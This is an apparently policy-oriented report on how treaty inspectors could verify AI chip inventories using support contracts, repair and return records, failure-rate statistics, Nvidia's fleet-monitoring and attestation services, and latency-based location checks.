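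Inspectors may be able to check some of this without access to customer files. Lawo's *DELL Hardware Support*, written for buyers of Lawo's broadcasting equipment, explains how to enter a Service Tag on Dell's support site and see the warranty and country of registration. An inspector could do this for every tag in a server room. If a machine in one country is registered in another, the operator should be able to explain when it moved.

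### What keeps an address accurate

The address in a support file is usually the one the customer gave the vendor. If the vendor delivered the machine, it knows where the machine went, but it has no automatic way of knowing whether the machine is still there.

Honest customers have good reason to keep the address on file up to date. When a server fails, replacement parts and sometimes a technician go to that address, and an expensive machine may stand idle until they arrive. The incentive is strongest for customers who pay for fast service. Under the 2023 DGX terms, customers with four-hour replacement must notify Nvidia when they move a system. If Nvidia does not offer four-hour service at the new site, the customer gets the best service available there. Even if Nvidia does offer it, replacements may be slower for up to four weeks after the move.

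Moving a computer abroad can give its owner another reason to contact the vendor. If the move is permanent, which Dell defines as six months or more, Dell honors the service contract only in the country of purchase until the customer asks to transfer it. Even then, the service may be unavailable, since Dell does not offer every service everywhere.

Some contracts involve more checking. To qualify for ProSupport One, a customer must have at least 1,000 supported Dell products or meet a revenue threshold. All its eligible products must be in the same data center and under the contract. A Dell account manager checks the customer's address when the service begins, and the customer is entitled to up to two visits a year. Dell may also audit whether the customer still qualifies. Dell's records for these customers are probably among its best, because leaving a server off the contract would break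 its terms.

All of these incentives depend on the customer wanting service. A smuggler who has sent servers to a forbidden country may buy spare parts elsewhere rather than tell the vendor where the servers are. Nvidia can suspend the account of anyone who gives false information, but this will not deter an owner who never uses the account. A customer can also give an office address, accept parts there and drive them to another building. The address is therefore less reliable for owners whom inspectors have more reason to suspect.

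Addresses also go out of date when nobody updates them. If a support file and a declaration disagree, inspectors should ask for delivery papers and see the hardware in person before concluding that anyone has lied.

### Owners with thin files

There seems to be no public estimate of the share of AI accelerators under a support contract. Dell's *ProSupport Infrastructure Suite Datasheet* claims more than 250 million supported assets, but that figure covers all kinds of Dell products, so it is almost no use for estimating accelerator coverage. It is still possible to work out which kinds of owner are likely to leave gaps in the records.

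**Hyperscalers**, the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, often order servers built to their own designs, keep their own spare parts and repair the servers themselves. Outside companies may therefore have few or no support records even for a very large number of chips. The hyperscalers' internal asset databases are probably excellent, since they need to find failed machines among hundreds of thousands, but these belong to the company being inspected. For an independent list, inspectors would need Nvidia's shipment files and the build records of the factories that assembled the servers.

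**Older equipment** may have a good record that is years out of date. A company that bought a server in 2023 with three years of support would have lost that support in 2026 unless it renewed. The vendor may keep the record after support ends, but the customer no longer has a reason to correct it. Renewal eventually becomes impossible. Nvidia's *References and Guidelines* describes a typical service obligation of five years after the company announces the end of a product's sales, and Nvidia offers no renewals beyond the end of the product's service life. Older accelerators can still do useful work after that, particularly in large numbers.

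Buyers of used hardware have little reason to register with Nvidia, because they cannot take over the seller's support. The seller also gains nothing by reporting the sale. Dell lets a service contract move with the server, which gives the buyer a reason to register while some of the contract remains. A maker that wanted its records to follow hardware through resale could do the same. Neither rule would help much in tracking chips sold separately from their server. If a dealer takes eight modules out of a server and sells them to eight buyers, Dell's contract stays with the chassis.

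**Data centers that use gaming cards** have a reason not to ask the maker for repairs. Nvidia's warranty on GeForce cards excludes data-center use, and using the cards that way voids it. An owner of several thousand cards who asked for a repair would risk revealing that use. Each card matters less than an H100, but the draft treaty's threshold depends on a cluster's total capacity, and a large enough cluster of gaming cards would exceed it.

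Companies that design chips for their own use, such as Google with its TPUs, may have no sales or support records for them. Rental accounts can't replace these records, because they show only how much computing each customer rented, and Google can run many customers' work on the same chips over time. To check that Google's asset database was complete, inspectors would have to compare it with records from the companies that made and assembled the chips.

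Huawei is a harder case because little is public about how it registers Ascend servers after a sale. The boards have serial numbers, so Huawei could keep a support file for each one, but its published material does not appear to show whether such files name the end user and the site. American inspectors would need to know this before agreeing to exchange Nvidia's and Dell's files for Huawei's. They could ask for a sample file with the customer's name removed and compare its fields with those in Dell's transfer form.

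## Repair and return records

When a customer returns a faulty chip, a company in the supply chain handles that particular board again, often for the first time since the sale. A return is better evidence of who had the board than an address in a support file, because the customer must have had the board to send it, and whoever receives it can read the serial number independently. But returns cover only faulty chips whose owners are willing to send them back.

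### From fault to replacement

A return merchandise authorization, or RMA, is the maker's approval and record of the return of a faulty unit. Nvidia publishes much of its procedure. For a data-center GPU, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The GPU fails, and its driver writes a numbered error code to the server's log. Code 79, for example, means that the GPU has "fallen off the bus", so the server can no longer communicate with it.
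2. The operator collects evidence. In Nvidia's *GPU Debug Guidelines* (2026), the company asks for a description of the fault, the server's configuration, the relevant logs and the output of a script called nvidia-bug-report. The operator sends these to the server maker with a support ticket.
3. The operator rules out other causes and writes down the steps it took. Nvidia's *RMA Process*, an older guide from March 2023, recommends reseating the board, putting a working board in its place, and trying the suspect board in another machine.
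4. The operator or the server maker runs the field diagnostic, Nvidia's most thorough test of a GPU, which produces its own log. Nvidia usually requires this test before an RMA can start.
5. A support engineer checks that the customer has a valid entitlement and that the unit needs replacing. Nvidia gives each request a case number and links it to the customer's account.
6. The company approves the RMA, notifies the customer and ships a replacement to the address on file. In an "advance" RMA, the replacement goes out before the faulty unit comes back.
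7. The customer ships the faulty unit. Nvidia allows ten days from the replacement's arrival.
8. The company that receives the unit repairs or scraps it. Nvidia publishes little about its records at this stage, though inspectors would need them to know whether the chip still exists.

The logs may be more useful to inspectors than the return itself. The output of nvidia-bug-report includes readings from nvidia-smi, so a report of one fault in an eight-chip server could give the serial numbers of all eight chips and show that they were in the same machine on a particular date.

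Nvidia also sets numerical limits for some faults. Under its *RMA Policy*, a GPU qualifies for return if it fails to replace a faulty row of memory with a spare and the field diagnostic confirms the failure. The replacement can fail, for example, because the GPU has already replaced eight rows in the same bank. Blackwell GPUs can sometimes recover by switching to a spare memory channel. Their owners may therefore return fewer for memory faults than H100 owners did, so inspectors should not assume the two models have the same return rate.

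Customers usually have to go through the server maker to replace a GPU, so the server maker keeps the main return records. Nvidia's *Solution Support Packages* (2025) lists a return service for networking equipment, but only troubleshooting for models from the H100 to the GB300. If Dell collects a faulty H100 and sends it on to Nvidia, Nvidia may see only that Dell returned it. Inspectors would then need Dell's records to identify the customer and Nvidia's to find out what happened to the board.

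A server maker may also organize its files by server. In *GPU Not Detected, Slow, or Crashing*, Hill tells customers of Exxact, which builds GPU servers, to have their Exxact serial number ready before they start. Inspectors could use that number to find the sales record, but they would still have to look in the case file for the GPU's own serial number.

A return does not prove that a chip was defective. Exxact's *GPU Hardware Failure* warns that faults in motherboards, slots and power supplies often make the GPU look dead. A return also does not prove that the chip ever did useful work, since some equipment arrives broken. Armstrong lists "dead on arrival" among the standard terms in Nvidia's support guide.

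### What a replacement does to the list

Suppose chip A fails and chip B replaces it. The operator's list should lose A's serial number and gain B's, but not on the same day. If B arrives on 5 March and A reaches the repair center on 20 March, the operator has both chips, or has one in the post, for 15 days. With 100 replacements a year, the average number of surplus chips at any time is

*100 × 15 ÷ 365 ≈ 4*

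An operator without advance replacement has the opposite problem. *SIGMA (2025)*, a study of a training cluster built on newly released accelerators, found that outside servicing of these chips was the main limit on how fast the operator could repair its machines. If each of the 100 chips is away for 60 days, about 16 are off site on an average day. Inspectors can check both groups against shipping papers. Without those papers, they might mistake a normal repair backlog for diversion.

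This routine would conflict with the 14 days' notice of transfers in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because Nvidia wants the faulty unit shipped within ten days and a broken GPU would probably not count as an emergency. States could solve this by approving repair shipments in advance, provided that the sender and the receiver both report the serial number. Chip A would also have to stay on a list until someone certified its destruction.

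If the repair succeeds, the company may use chip A to replace a failed chip for another customer, perhaps in another country. An inspector who finds A there six months later needs the repair file to distinguish it from a smuggled chip. Repair can also separate a chip's identifiers. If a technician moves the processor to a new board, the device key moves with it but the printed serial number stays on the old board, so the register would need to record the new pairing.

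A dishonest operator could use repair returns to hide working chips from inspectors. The simplest method is to sell a working chip and record it as returned for repair. Inspectors can detect this by asking the repair company for a matching receipt. A more careful operator could buy a dead board, attach the working chip's label to it and send it in. The repair company would then confirm the return, and the operator would still have a working chip that others believed was scrap. A technician could catch this by reading the serial number stored on the board, but only if the dead board still responds. If it doesn't, an inspector would want photographs and a physical examination before accepting that the chip is scrap.

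Researchers have used serial numbers to reconstruct the histories of individual GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with one GPU in each of its thousands of nodes. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations (2025)* draws on a public dataset of these GPUs' serial numbers, locations, failures and lifespans, which earlier researchers compiled from repeated inventories and error logs. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data (2023)* describes two kinds of error that were typical signs of failing resistors on the boards and often led to replacement. All this information came from the records of a cooperative operator, and a vendor may have far less.

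### Measured failure rates

Most published studies don't show how many returns a fleet should produce, because they count interruptions to training jobs. A job that uses thousands of GPUs may stop when one fails, but the operator can often restart it on the same hardware.

*Leto (2026)* distinguishes two kinds of failure. After a "hardware-operable failure", training can resume on the same machines and GPUs without a reset, repair or replacement. A "fatal failure" requires one of these before anyone can use the affected hardware again. A reset may be enough, so a fatal failure doesn't necessarily lead to a return.

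The best-known figures come from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, which the company described in 2024. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that the run used up to 16,384 H100s for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them due to hardware. This works out at about 17 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later, larger Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about 10 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year. Hardware, including storage drives, cables and switches, caused 78 percent of the interruptions. Those attributed to the GPU's memory, processor or cooling contact made up about a third of all interruptions, or roughly 3 per 100 GPUs per year.

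That differs from a return rate because one bad unit can stop a job many times before anyone finds it. In the same study, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for running GPU clusters, found a similar concentration in its study of 504 B200s. Over 73 days, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Some exclusions were precautions, so they don't all represent faults.

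Lablup also recorded 17 failure events in 55 days. Ten of them had GPU error codes, and the standard response to each of these codes was a restart, reset or reboot. Some of the GPUs may have needed replacing later, but there is no way to tell how many from the event count.

*DumpsterCluster (2026)* separates incidents from replacements most clearly. It reports 58 incidents in a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia GPU model from 2017. Restarting software or rebooting a machine resolved 50 of them. The other eight required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU.

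| Study | Fleet and period | Events | Events per 100 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 run, cited by Lablup | Up to 16,384 H100s, 54 days | 419 interruptions | About 17 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | About 10 |
| Lablup | 504 B200s, 55 days | 17 failure events | About 22 |
| *DumpsterCluster* | 128 used V100s, one year | 58 incidents | About 45 |
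| *DumpsterCluster* | The same | 1 GPU replaced | About 0.8 |

An inspector who counted the 58 incidents as returns would overestimate the number of replaced GPUs by a factor of 58, because only one was replaced. One replacement is too few to give a reliable rate, since a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 4 percent a year could plausibly have produced it by chance. The researchers had also stress-tested the boards beforehand, which would have removed some of the weak ones.

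Error logs correspond even less closely to returns. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 Nvidia GPUs in an Illinois supercomputer over 855 days. Errors on the links between GPUs occurred about every seven hours across the system, and in a third of cases the job still finished. The operators replaced GPUs that repeatedly failed to repair their own memory, but the study gives rates for errors, not replacements.

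*ReviveMoE (2026)* cites much higher figures from IBM, which saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month. That would be 24 to 60 percent over a year. Many of the failures required repair by the vendor, but the figures cover hardware in general, so it's hard to say how many accelerators were returned.

Failure rates also vary by model and production batch. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, possibly because they have more memory. For Titan, *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions (2025)* used only the older batch of GPUs because including the others could have caused large biases. There is no single return rate for AI chips, so the 5 percent a year in the examples below is an illustration, not an estimate.

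### Testing for missing returns

If a fleet of *N* chips has a return rate of *r* per year, the expected number of returns over *t* years is

*λ = N × r × t*

If chips fail independently of each other, the probability of no returns at all is approximately

*P(0) = e^(−λ)*

If 5 percent of chips are returned each year, the expected number of returns (λ) from 2,000 chips is 100. The actual number would usually fall between about 80 and 120, and the chance of no returns is effectively zero. If a company declares 2,000 working H100s under a support contract and the server maker receives no returns from it in a year, the discrepancy needs an explanation. The chips may have gone elsewhere, and the company would have none to send back.

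For a fleet of 64 chips, or eight ordinary H100 servers, the expected number of returns is 3.2, and the probability of no returns is *e*^(−3.2), or about 4 percent. That is low enough to justify questioning the owner but not accusing them, because inspectors who examined the files of 200 honest owners with 64 chips each would expect about eight to show no returns. The probability that any one honest owner would have no returns for two years is about 0.2 percent.

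Uncertainty about the rate affects the small fleet much more than the large one. At the rate in *DumpsterCluster*, an owner of 64 chips would expect half a return a year and would have a 61 percent chance of none. The owner of 2,000 chips would still expect about 16 and would have about a 1 in 6 million chance of none. So the test can work for a large fleet even if inspectors are wrong about the rate by a factor of six.

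Chips from the same batch in the same building do not fail independently. Suppose half of all 64-chip fleets come from good batches with a return rate of 1 percent, and half from bad batches with a rate of 9 percent. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance that a randomly chosen fleet has no returns rises from 4 percent to about 26 percent. Inspectors could reduce this problem by comparing a fleet with others of the same model and production date.

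An empty file can also have many innocent explanations. The owner may repair its own machines or have no current support contract. A reseller may have returned the chips under its own name. Some chips may hardly have been used. The H100s in the Illinois study were still new to the system and averaged only 20 percent utilization. Inspectors should therefore ask for the operator's maintenance log before drawing conclusions. A real fleet produces error codes, tickets and spare-parts orders even if nothing goes back to the maker, and inventing a consistent year of these records for 2,000 chips would be a lot of work.

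A partial shortfall is much weaker evidence than a complete absence. If the 2,000-chip fleet produces 60 returns instead of the expected 100, 800 chips could be missing, or every chip could be in place and the return rate could be 3 percent instead of 5.

### Estimating a fleet from its returns

Inspectors could also reverse the calculation to estimate an unknown fleet. If *R* is the number of returns in *t* years and *c* is the share of replaced chips that reach the maker's files, then

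*N ≈ R ÷ (r × c × t)*

Suppose a maker's files contain 100 returns from one country in a year:

| Assumed return rate per year | Fleet if every replaced chip is in the files | Fleet if only half are |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 500 | 1,000 |

The same 100 returns give results ranging from 500 to 20,000 chips. Random variation alone would give a much narrower range, about 1,600 to 2,400, if the rate were known to be 5 percent and the files were complete. Collecting more returns would narrow that range but would not make the assumed rate more accurate.

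A better approach is to measure the return rate on a fleet of known size. If inspectors have verified 5,000 chips at one site and its owner returned 150 of them in a year, the rate there is 3 percent. The 100 returns would suggest a fleet of about 3,300. This works only if the chips in the unknown fleet are of similar age and model, are used about as hard and go to the same repairers, which is unlikely if the owner is hiding chips.

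Counting in the wrong unit can also cause large errors. If technicians replace a four-chip Blackwell board because one chip has failed, an inspector who counts all four chips as failures would overestimate the fleet's size by a factor of four.

The individual serial numbers in the file are more useful than the estimate. If 40 of the 100 returned chips never appeared in the country's declarations, inspectors can ask about those 40 chips, whatever the return rate. The fault reports may add many more serial numbers. In a fleet of 2,000 chips in 250 servers, 100 faults spread at random among the servers would affect about 83 of them. If each report lists all eight GPUs in the server, inspectors would learn the serial numbers of roughly 660 chips, a third of the fleet, from 100 returns.

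### Refusal of service and independent repair

Smuggled chips are largely absent from repair and return records because Nvidia does not service them. In March 2026, after US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it "does not provide any service or support for such systems" (*Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware*, 2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same point in June and argued that attempts to build data centers from smuggled parts would fail (The Next Web, 2026).

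*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms (2025)*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes about a dozen small companies that repair advanced Nvidia chips in China. Two in Shenzhen said they mostly fixed H100s, which the United States had banned from export to China, along with A100s and other models. One repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room for 256 servers, and the other could repair up to 200 a month. Nvidia could not legally repair or replace restricted products in China, although buying and repairing them was legal under Chinese law.

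These repairs were cheap compared with a new chip. One company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800), and the other charged about a tenth of the GPU's original price. Their services included finding and repairing circuit board and memory faults and replacing broken parts. A smuggled chip therefore costs more to run without official support, but it evidently remains usable.

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips based on these repairs differ by a factor of more than 80. Together, the two companies claimed a maximum of 700 repairs a month, or 8,400 a year. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which would imply a fleet of 17,000 to 42,000 chips. If 5 percent of chips needed repair each year, the same repairs would imply 168,000. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* combined the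 larger company's figure with the number of firms. A dozen firms each making 500 repairs a month would make 72,000 a year, which would imply 1.4 million chips at the same 5 percent rate. All of these estimates rest on claimed capacity rather than counted repairs, and some of the chips may have been legal imports.

More recent evidence confirms that the missing chips exist, but sources disagree on how many there are. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that smuggled GPUs make up about a third of China's AI computing power and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported that a security firm had identified 32 banned chips in the company's network. Nvidia replied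 that diversion in recent court cases amounted to less than half of one percent.

Nvidia's figure and Epoch's may conflict less than they appear to, because Nvidia's seems to be a share of its own products and Epoch's a share of China's computing power. Nvidia also said that tens of millions of its GPUs were in service in approved countries. Half a percent of 20 million would be 100,000 chips, though Nvidia didn't say how many of its GPUs were AI accelerators. A fleet of that size would matter a great deal to a treaty, and few of its repairs would appear in Nvidia's records.

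Some owners of diverted chips may still leave a record by asking for support. Nvidia opens a support case before an engineer checks the entitlement, so even a rejected request might include a serial number or a log. Inspectors should therefore ask for rejected cases as well as completed returns. A treaty could also give owners a reason to come forward by allowing makers to repair any registered chip, wherever it was first sold. For this to work in China, the United States would have to change its export rules.

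Independent repair shops probably have the best repair records for chips that stay outside the official system. A state could require these shops to report the serial number of each board they receive and each board they strip for parts. The state's own inspectors would have to enforce this, because the owners with the most to hide would pay for repairs without paperwork. The companies that spoke to Reuters asked not to be named because they feared scrutiny from either government.

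## Driver, firmware and online registration records

A chip needs its maker's software to do any work, so the maker may have a record of it even if it never breaks and its owner never asks for support. These records usually contain little detail. Nvidia learns almost nothing about individual chips when customers download drivers, update firmware or use paid software. But its fleet-monitoring and attestation services can identify each chip, and in late 2026 Nvidia made the monitoring compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI hardware) outside the United States.

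| Contact with Nvidia | What Nvidia can learn | Identity of the chip? | How often | Can the owner decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public driver download | An IP address, a product type and a version | No | Once per version, or never | Yes, by copying the file from elsewhere |
| Firmware behind a support login | The customer's account and the file it took | No | Occasionally | Yes, by not updating |
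| License server for paid software | The customer and the number of licenses | Usually not | At each renewal, if Nvidia runs the server | Yes, by running its own server |
| Fleet-monitoring software | Serial number, UUID, public IP address and condition | Yes, as the owner's software reports it | At enrollment, after changes, and through regular measurements | Usually, but not neoclouds outside the US |
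| Attestation service | Evidence signed with the device key | Yes | Daily or on demand | Yes, unless a contract requires it |

### Downloads and licenses

The number of driver downloads from Nvidia's public website is almost useless for estimating the number of chips. Users choose a product and an operating system, but Nvidia does not ask for a serial number. One administrator can download the file once and install it on 10,000 machines, while another may have a script that downloads it every night for a single machine.

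Firmware is the low-level software stored on the hardware. Nvidia distributes firmware for its own DGX systems through support accounts, and owners of other servers usually get it from the server maker. A download through an account is more useful to inspectors than an anonymous one because it can be linked to a customer, and a company that downloads firmware for an H100 server probably has at least one such server. Inspectors could look for accounts that downloaded firmware for models the customer never declared. They would not learn how many machines the customer had, since one file can update all of them.

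Some paid Nvidia software lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers on one server, share a GPU. Each virtual machine borrows a license from a license server and renews it periodically. If Nvidia runs the license server, it can see how many licenses the customer is using. But customers can also run a license server in their own building without an internet connection, and then Nvidia may know only how many licenses it sold. Neither figure is a count of chips, because one GPU can have several licenses. Large training jobs generally use whole GPUs and don't need this software.

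### Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced opt-in software that shows data-center operators the condition of their GPUs but cannot change how the GPUs run. It became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says it is free and supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it excludes the A100 and older chips.

The owner creates an enrollment token on Nvidia's website and installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The server should appear in the online list within about one to five minutes, according to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide.

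Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent collects, including each GPU's serial number, UUID, model and firmware version, and the server's public IP address, last restart time and disk serial numbers. The agent collects these data once per machine and again when something changes. Nvidia says it collects the GPU's serial number for warranty, RMA and inventory work, which suggests that the number should match the one in Nvidia's return files.

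The agent also takes regular measurements, including the lifetime error counts that could help inspectors spot a swapped board. Inspectors would get only a few readings per chip from visits, but could get a nearly continuous series from Fleet Intelligence.

The location data are weaker. The owner's side supplies a label called a compute zone, and Nvidia displays "Unassigned" if the label is missing. An operator could label a server in Shenzhen "Singapore". The IP address is a better clue, but an operator can route traffic through another country. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. This is compatible with Nvidia's list if "location data" means something more precise than an IP address.

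Nvidia published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it sends. But a dishonest customer can alter the code and report the serial numbers of chips it has already sold. Without attestation, these records are essentially the owner's declaration, sent automatically. They may also list a chip twice, because Nvidia offers the service to cloud tenants as well as owners. Inspectors would have to count distinct serial numbers rather than add up the customers' totals.

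Nvidia has been making the software harder to refuse. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States. Its stated aim, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, is for customers to be able to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

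Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is probably a few percent of the relevant chips at most, if they number in the millions, as Scher and Thiergart estimate. Nvidia gave no timetable for the new requirement and no exact method for checking locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

### The attestation service

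Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service makes it much harder for an owner to report a chip that doesn't exist. The Fleet Intelligence agent sends the service a report that the GPU has signed with its device key. The service compares the measurements in the report with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, and the customer sees a pass or a fail in its inventory.

Nvidia runs these checks daily or whenever the customer asks. A year of daily passes would be good evidence that a chip existed and was working throughout the year. Inspectors would want Nvidia to keep the signed evidence as well as the result, so that they could check the signatures themselves instead of taking Nvidia's word for each pass.

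Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It lists H100s, but an inspector who wanted a signed reply from one would have to use another service, such as Intel's. Owners who use attestation for confidential computing can also choose a different verifier, and Nvidia may then have no record of the check.

### How a delay limits distance

A pass does not show where the chip is, but timing the reply puts a limit on how far away it can be. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Brass and Aarne propose doing this with "landmarks", which are trusted servers at known places. A landmark challenges the chip's device key and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. If *T* is the round-trip time and *v* is the fastest speed at which the signal could travel, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

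*d ≤ v × T ÷ 2*

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, then

*d ≤ 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km*

The chip is normally much closer than this, because cables take indirect routes, and network equipment and signing add delay. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, the limit is at least 500 km even when the landmark is in the same building. The verifier could subtract the signing time, but only if it was sure that nobody could make the chip sign faster.

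An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply proves very little. If a chip had been smuggled into China, its slow reply to a landmark in Malaysia would fail to prove that it was in Malaysia, and the owner would have to explain why, but the reply alone would not reveal the smuggling.

Verifiers could assume typical internet speeds to get a smaller circle of possible locations, but IAPS warns that a cheat could lease less congested private fiber and reply faster than they expect. The essay *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* bases its time limit on the speed of radio signals through the air, which is faster still at nearly 300 km per millisecond. If a landmark is 900 km from a border, a reply has to arrive within 6 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the other side. A chip on ordinary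 fiber can reply that quickly only if it is within 600 km of the landmark, so verifiers would need many landmarks near borders.

With several landmarks, the chip must be somewhere inside all their circles. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this method on a rented cloud machine. The measured delays ruled out nine of 11 false data-center locations and were consistent with the true one. One of the 169 measuring points that responded had apparently registered the wrong position, since its reply time was physically impossible. It could be discarded because the others agreed, but inspectors should verify the positions of their landmarks in advance.

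IAPS puts the accuracy of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, which is enough to tell some countries apart but not two buildings in the same city. GPS is far more precise, but IAPS notes that someone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment, and data-center walls often block them. IAPS thinks a software-only timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

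Timing reveals when messages are being relayed to a distant chip, but not when someone has extracted the chip's private key and put it in a computer near the landmark. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying the GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a key. Their prototype recognized GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

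### Additions to a serial list, and gaps

A serial list records where a chip should be, while a signed and timed reply from the chip shows that it was working within a certain distance of a given place on a given day. In the earlier example, an operator with two buildings moved chips between visits to hide the sale of 1,000. Inspectors could instead challenge all 10,000 declared chips within the same few minutes. The operator would then pass only if the 1,000 sold chips were close enough to reply in time and their new owner cooperated.

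Regular replies would also help inspectors decide which chips to check first. Suppose 9,600 of the 10,000 chips reply on a given day. If repair records and the list of spares account for 250 of the other 400, the inspectors can start with the remaining 150.

A chip that is not reporting online may be in a crate, a repair shop, a building without internet access or another country. Avellar rates timing checks as highly effective but notes that they reveal little during shipping and storage, before anyone switches the chips on. Treaty inspectors could require owners to power up stored chips at intervals, or inspect them in person.

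Online records are also much better at confirming listed chips than at finding unlisted ones. An owner who wants to hide a chip can leave it unenrolled and install drivers from a USB stick. Some undeclared chips may still appear in the records by mistake, for example if a buyer of used hardware enrolls it to get free health monitoring. Inspectors should compare every serial number in Nvidia's service with the states' declarations, but finding no discrepancies would be only weak evidence that the declarations are complete.

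### The Chip Security Act and export rules

Export controls rely on somebody being able to detect a chip's diversion through a third country, but Ansari points out that they provide no means of doing so. The Chip Security Act aims to provide one. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

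By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law but had not yet passed. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the Act had changed little in the negotiations.

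The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination as one such mechanism. The requirement therefore need not mean electronic tracking, despite much of the press coverage. The department would choose the mechanism and would have up to a year after the Act became law to impose the requirement. ZDNet Korea adds that the department would have to write rules for reporting unapproved movements and changes of end user, but could waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness.

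If the department chose inventories, American companies might have regularly updated lists of exported chips and their locations, which would be very useful to treaty inspectors. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare for each visit. The lists would also omit every chip that stayed in the United States, and China would presumably want to count those first.

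No 2026 export rule already in force appears to require location checks on individual chips. The Commerce Department's remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November, covers who uses the chips. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* describes it as requiring a license to send advanced accelerators to data centers that serve countries barred from buying them. An existing program for approved foreign data centers comes closer to item-level accounting. Avellar notes that members must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, whereas the general record-keeping rules do not require such logs.

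### Objections from vendors and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence is stronger evidence that it considers some form of tracking practical. "Untested" is still partly fair, because a system that works for cooperative customers may not work against smugglers.

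Nvidia also rejected proposals for tracking hardware, saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. In response to the more general worry about new vulnerabilities, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, argues that modern GPUs can already attest to their state, so a software update would be enough and would introduce no new hardware weakness. That answers the objection to extra hardware, but a program that regularly sends data out of every server could still have security flaws.

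The Chinese government has similar worries and less reason to trust Nvidia. Parameter, an investment site, reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against adding security vulnerabilities and blocked domestic technology companies from buying its hardware after security reviews. Nvidia responds to such fears by saying that customers install the agent themselves and can read its code, and that the agent cannot switch off their chips. These assurances are unlikely to satisfy China, because customers cannot inspect the chip's firmware by reading the agent's code, and the agent sends data to a company under American jurisdiction.

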